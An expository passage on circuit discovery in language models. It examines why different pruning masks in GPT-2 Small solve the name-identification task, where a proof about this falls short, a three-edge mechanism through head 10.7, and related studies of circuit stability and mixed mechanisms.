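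The 96 shared edges may be essential to both masks, which would mean that the masks are less independent than they look. Otherwise, the second mask works only when the rest of the model is switched off, which would suggest that the search constructed the behaviour rather than finding it in the model. DiscoGP also rewards masks whose removal reduces the model to chance performance, so the search may have picked edges because removing them damages the model.

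### What twenty runs have in common

When Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every mask, compared with 20 edges without the penalty. The masks found with the penalty kept 929 edges on average, and together they used 7,382, or 23% of the graph.

An edge counts here only if it appears in all 20 masks. If each run independently had an 80% chance of keeping an important edge, the chance that all 20 would keep it is about 1%. The intersection can therefore shrink even when most masks share many edges. Counting the edges that most runs keep would be more informative.

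With only the 11 edges kept and everything else set to zero, the model chooses the right name more than 90% of the time, compared with an average of 99.6% for the full masks. The other edges in a typical mask, of which there are more than 900, vary between runs and add less than ten percentage points. Specifying the 11 edges takes about 140 bits, while specifying a typical mask takes about 6,100.

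Finding 20 working masks proves only that at least 20 exist, which lowers the upper limit on $-\log_2 f$ by $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits. A large reduction requires evidence that many edges are interchangeable. Suppose that 100 edges in the 1,158-edge mask could be replaced by any other 100. There would then be about $2^{969}$ working masks of that size, and the upper limit would fall from about 7,200 bits to 6,240. A researcher could test this by replacing random groups of edges and recording how often the mask still works.

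### Stricter targets give more similar masks

The training target strongly affects how much the masks agree. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from different random seeds with two targets, the intact model's full output (the usual target) and the right answer alone.

| Task | Target | Lowest overlap between two runs | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | right answer | 0.064 | 320 | 98.7% |
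| Names | full output | 0.340 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Python documentation | right answer | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Python documentation | full output | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

Requiring a mask to match the full output rules out many masks that only get the answer right, so the remaining ones resemble each other more. Chen and colleagues regard this stability as only apparent, because the extra shared edges may preserve general features of the output unrelated to the task. That may be true of some of those edges. But many of the alternative masks may exist only because choosing between two names is a weak requirement.

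Methods that don't train a mask are unstable too. ACDC goes through the heads in a layer in an arbitrary order. When Chen and colleagues shuffled that order, the circuits for the name task had 174 edges in common, out of 608 that appeared in at least one circuit. With zeros instead of values from altered inputs, the circuits had 302 edges in common out of 6,951.

### The collision proof

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. It is related to the subset-sum results for random weights, but involves finding two subsets with nearly the same sum rather than one subset that reaches a chosen target.

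The proof treats each edge as adding a fixed amount to each output number. A mask's effect is then the sum of the contributions from the edges it keeps. Let $E$ be the number of edges, $s$ the number a mask keeps, $B$ the largest contribution any edge makes to any output number, and $D$ the total number of output numbers over all prompts. Each sum lies between $-sB$ and $sB$. Divide that range into steps of size $\delta$, so that the possible outputs fall into boxes. If there are more masks than boxes,

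$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

then at least two masks must land in the same box, and none of their outputs differ by more than $\delta$. If an average box also holds more masks than could heavily overlap with any one of them, some pair in a box has low overlap. Finally, if both masks' outputs are close enough to the intact model's, they give the same answers as the model, because a small change can't reverse a clear preference.

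The counting condition compares the number of bits in a mask with the number of bits in the outputs it has to match. There are about $2^{7205}$ masks that keep 1,158 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges. If no edge contributes more than $\delta$, each output number takes about 11 bits, so the condition holds for up to about 640 numbers. That would cover 640 prompts if the only output is the difference between the scores of two names. If the output is the whole vocabulary, a single prompt has 50,257 numbers, which is too many for any set of masks over these edges. The proof uses a simpler graph with one edge for each head and perceptron. This model would have 156 such edges, enough for only about 20 output numbers.

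A more serious gap is that two masks in the same box agree with each other but may not agree with the intact model. Two of the toy unit's eight masks never output 1, so they match each other on every input but don't match the intact unit. Chen and colleagues state that the colliding masks are also close to the full model, but the collision doesn't imply this, so it has to be assumed.

The proof also leaves out normalization layers and assumes that an edge contributes the same amount regardless of which other edges the mask keeps. That assumption is reasonable when a mask deletes only a few edges, but these masks delete more than 95% of them. The experiments therefore provide much better evidence than the theorem does that different masks can do the same task.

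### How three edges choose a name

Chen and colleagues searched all subsets of the 11 common edges to find the smallest working mask. Three edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They run from the token embeddings to the first perceptron, from there to the value input of attention head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), and from that head to the output.

Head 10.7 is a surprising head to find in such a mask. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand how GPT-2 Small performs the name task, and described a circuit of 26 heads. Some of them detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name movers" then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which also attends to names but lowers the score of the name it attends to. When Wang and colleagues replaced its direct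 contribution to the output with one from a sentence about other people, the model's preference for the right name increased.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that the head also does this on ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely. In "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score for a second "love", which helps the model predict "war". They also examined the same path as the three-edge mask, from the embeddings through the first perceptron and the head's value input to the output. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten whose scores the head lowers most.

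A head that works against the right name in the intact model produces the right name in the masked model, probably because the mask has deleted the head's query and key inputs. With zeros in their place, every token gets the same attention. "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" has 13 tokens, so the head gives each of them 1/13 of its attention and lowers each one's score. John appears twice and Mary once, so John's score falls about twice as far, which leaves Mary with the higher score.

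On this account, the mask selects the name that appears less often. It would make mistakes when the head suppresses one name much more strongly than another, which could explain why its accuracy is below 100%. An easy test is a sentence that mentions Mary three times and John twice, where the mask should select John.

If this is right, the three-edge mask is a clear case of construction. The head keeps its trained weights and still suppresses what it attends to, but in the intact model it opposes a name that other heads are promoting, while under the mask it is used to count names. The mask needs only 42 bits because the trained network already contains a head that suppresses tokens and a perceptron that feeds it. Because all 20 masks keep these three edges, they may depend partly on the same mechanism.

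### Whether any edge is indispensable

Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is essential. Their main evidence comes from cutting the edges in the otherwise intact model.

| Edges cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Embeddings to first perceptron | 99.9% |
| First perceptron to head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 to output | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
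| All three | 31.2% |

The intact model can do without any one of the three edges, but apparently not without two. Chen and colleagues describe the single cuts as cuts within the three-edge mask, but the table doesn't measure those, because the edges in the mask form a single chain and cutting any of them disconnects the output from the sentence.

The drop in accuracy after a second cut is hard to explain. One cut already breaks the chain, so a second can affect accuracy only through other connections. For instance, once the head's edge to the output is removed, cutting the head's input from the first perceptron affects only what the head sends to a few components in the last two layers, yet accuracy falls by 68 percentage points.

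It also falls well below the 50% that guessing would give. The damaged model must still somehow tell the names apart, since it picks the wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Losing a head that normally counts against the right name shouldn't have this effect. The result needs independent replication before anyone uses it as evidence.

Chen and colleagues also searched for masks that avoid the three edges, but found none with more than 80% accuracy on the full name task. When they deleted the three edges from masks they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. They then split the task by the order of the names. For each half, they found sparse masks that worked without the three edges.

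But the split makes the task much easier. In one half, the right answer is always the first name in the sentence, and in the other it is always the second, so a mask for either half can pick the right name by position alone. For the original task, the evidence suggests that the three edges are jointly important to sparse masks that run with everything else set to zero.

### Real redundancy

Different masks could also arise because a network performs a task in several ways, as the XOR network does. Wang and colleagues found some redundancy of this kind in GPT-2 Small. Several name mover heads do the same job, and "backup" heads take over if a researcher deletes the usual ones.

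Negative heads also help the model compensate for deleted heads. If a head that copies a name is deleted, negative head 10.7 has less to suppress, so it suppresses less. After deleting the three main name movers, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the recovery to head 10.7 and one other negative head.

Backup heads are a borderline case between discovery and construction. A mask that deletes the name movers and keeps the backups reveals an ability the model learned in training. However, the intact model doesn't rely on that ability for these sentences, so the mask doesn't explain how the model normally gets the answer. To tell whether two masks reflect parallel mechanisms, a researcher should check whether each mask's components contribute to the answer in the intact model.

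### Different circuits with one mechanism

Another reply is that masks with different edges may carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this in five Pythia language models, on a task where the model has to continue a token sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. The researchers ran ACDC separately on prompts made of rare, intermediate and common tokens, three times for each. The circuits differed between conditions, and those for rare tokens were larger, as if the model handled rare tokens in a special way.

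Several tests pointed to a single mechanism instead:

- Edges found only for one frequency band also improved performance on the others.
- The edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.
- Replacing internal activations from one band with those from another had little effect on the computation.

The tests could have missed an accuracy advantage smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, but they can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, they confirmed by deleting components that the two rules relied on different ones. When they ran the same tests on those six, they found that the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure.

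The study also found that a common way of evaluating circuits hides such differences. Some researchers keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, instead of only the chosen edges. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It also makes the bit count wrong, because the tested network contains many edges outside the mask.

These results don't transfer directly to Chen and colleagues' masks. ACDC starts from the intact model and removes edges that make little difference, while a penalty for overlap pushes mask training towards unusual combinations of edges. But the 11 edges that score over 90% by themselves suggest that those masks also share much of their mechanism, though it may not be the one the intact model uses.

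### One mask with several mechanisms

The opposite can happen too. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed equal numbers of addition and entity-binding examples and searched for a single circuit. In entity binding, the model has to recall, for example, which object is in box D. They scored every edge of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by its estimated effect and kept the top 5%. In the table, 1 means a circuit fully recovers the model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

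| Circuit found on | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit combines two mechanisms, but this can't be determined from its high scores.

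The same may happen within what researchers treat as a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that changed the grammar, the complexity or the kind of words, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for seven. For the name task, they transferred in both directions for only three of 21 pairs.

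Overlap was a poor guide to transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer. These circuits come from edge scores rather than trained masks, but a trained mask could merge mechanisms in the same way, since its objective also averages over all the examples.

Rai and colleagues recommend grouping the examples by which edges matter for each one, then searching for a separate circuit in each group. This can separate mechanisms that a single search would merge. However, a group that is too uniform can introduce a shortcut. For example, when the name task was split by word order, the masked model could answer by position. Each group needs enough variety to prevent this, and each mask needs testing on the other groups' examples.
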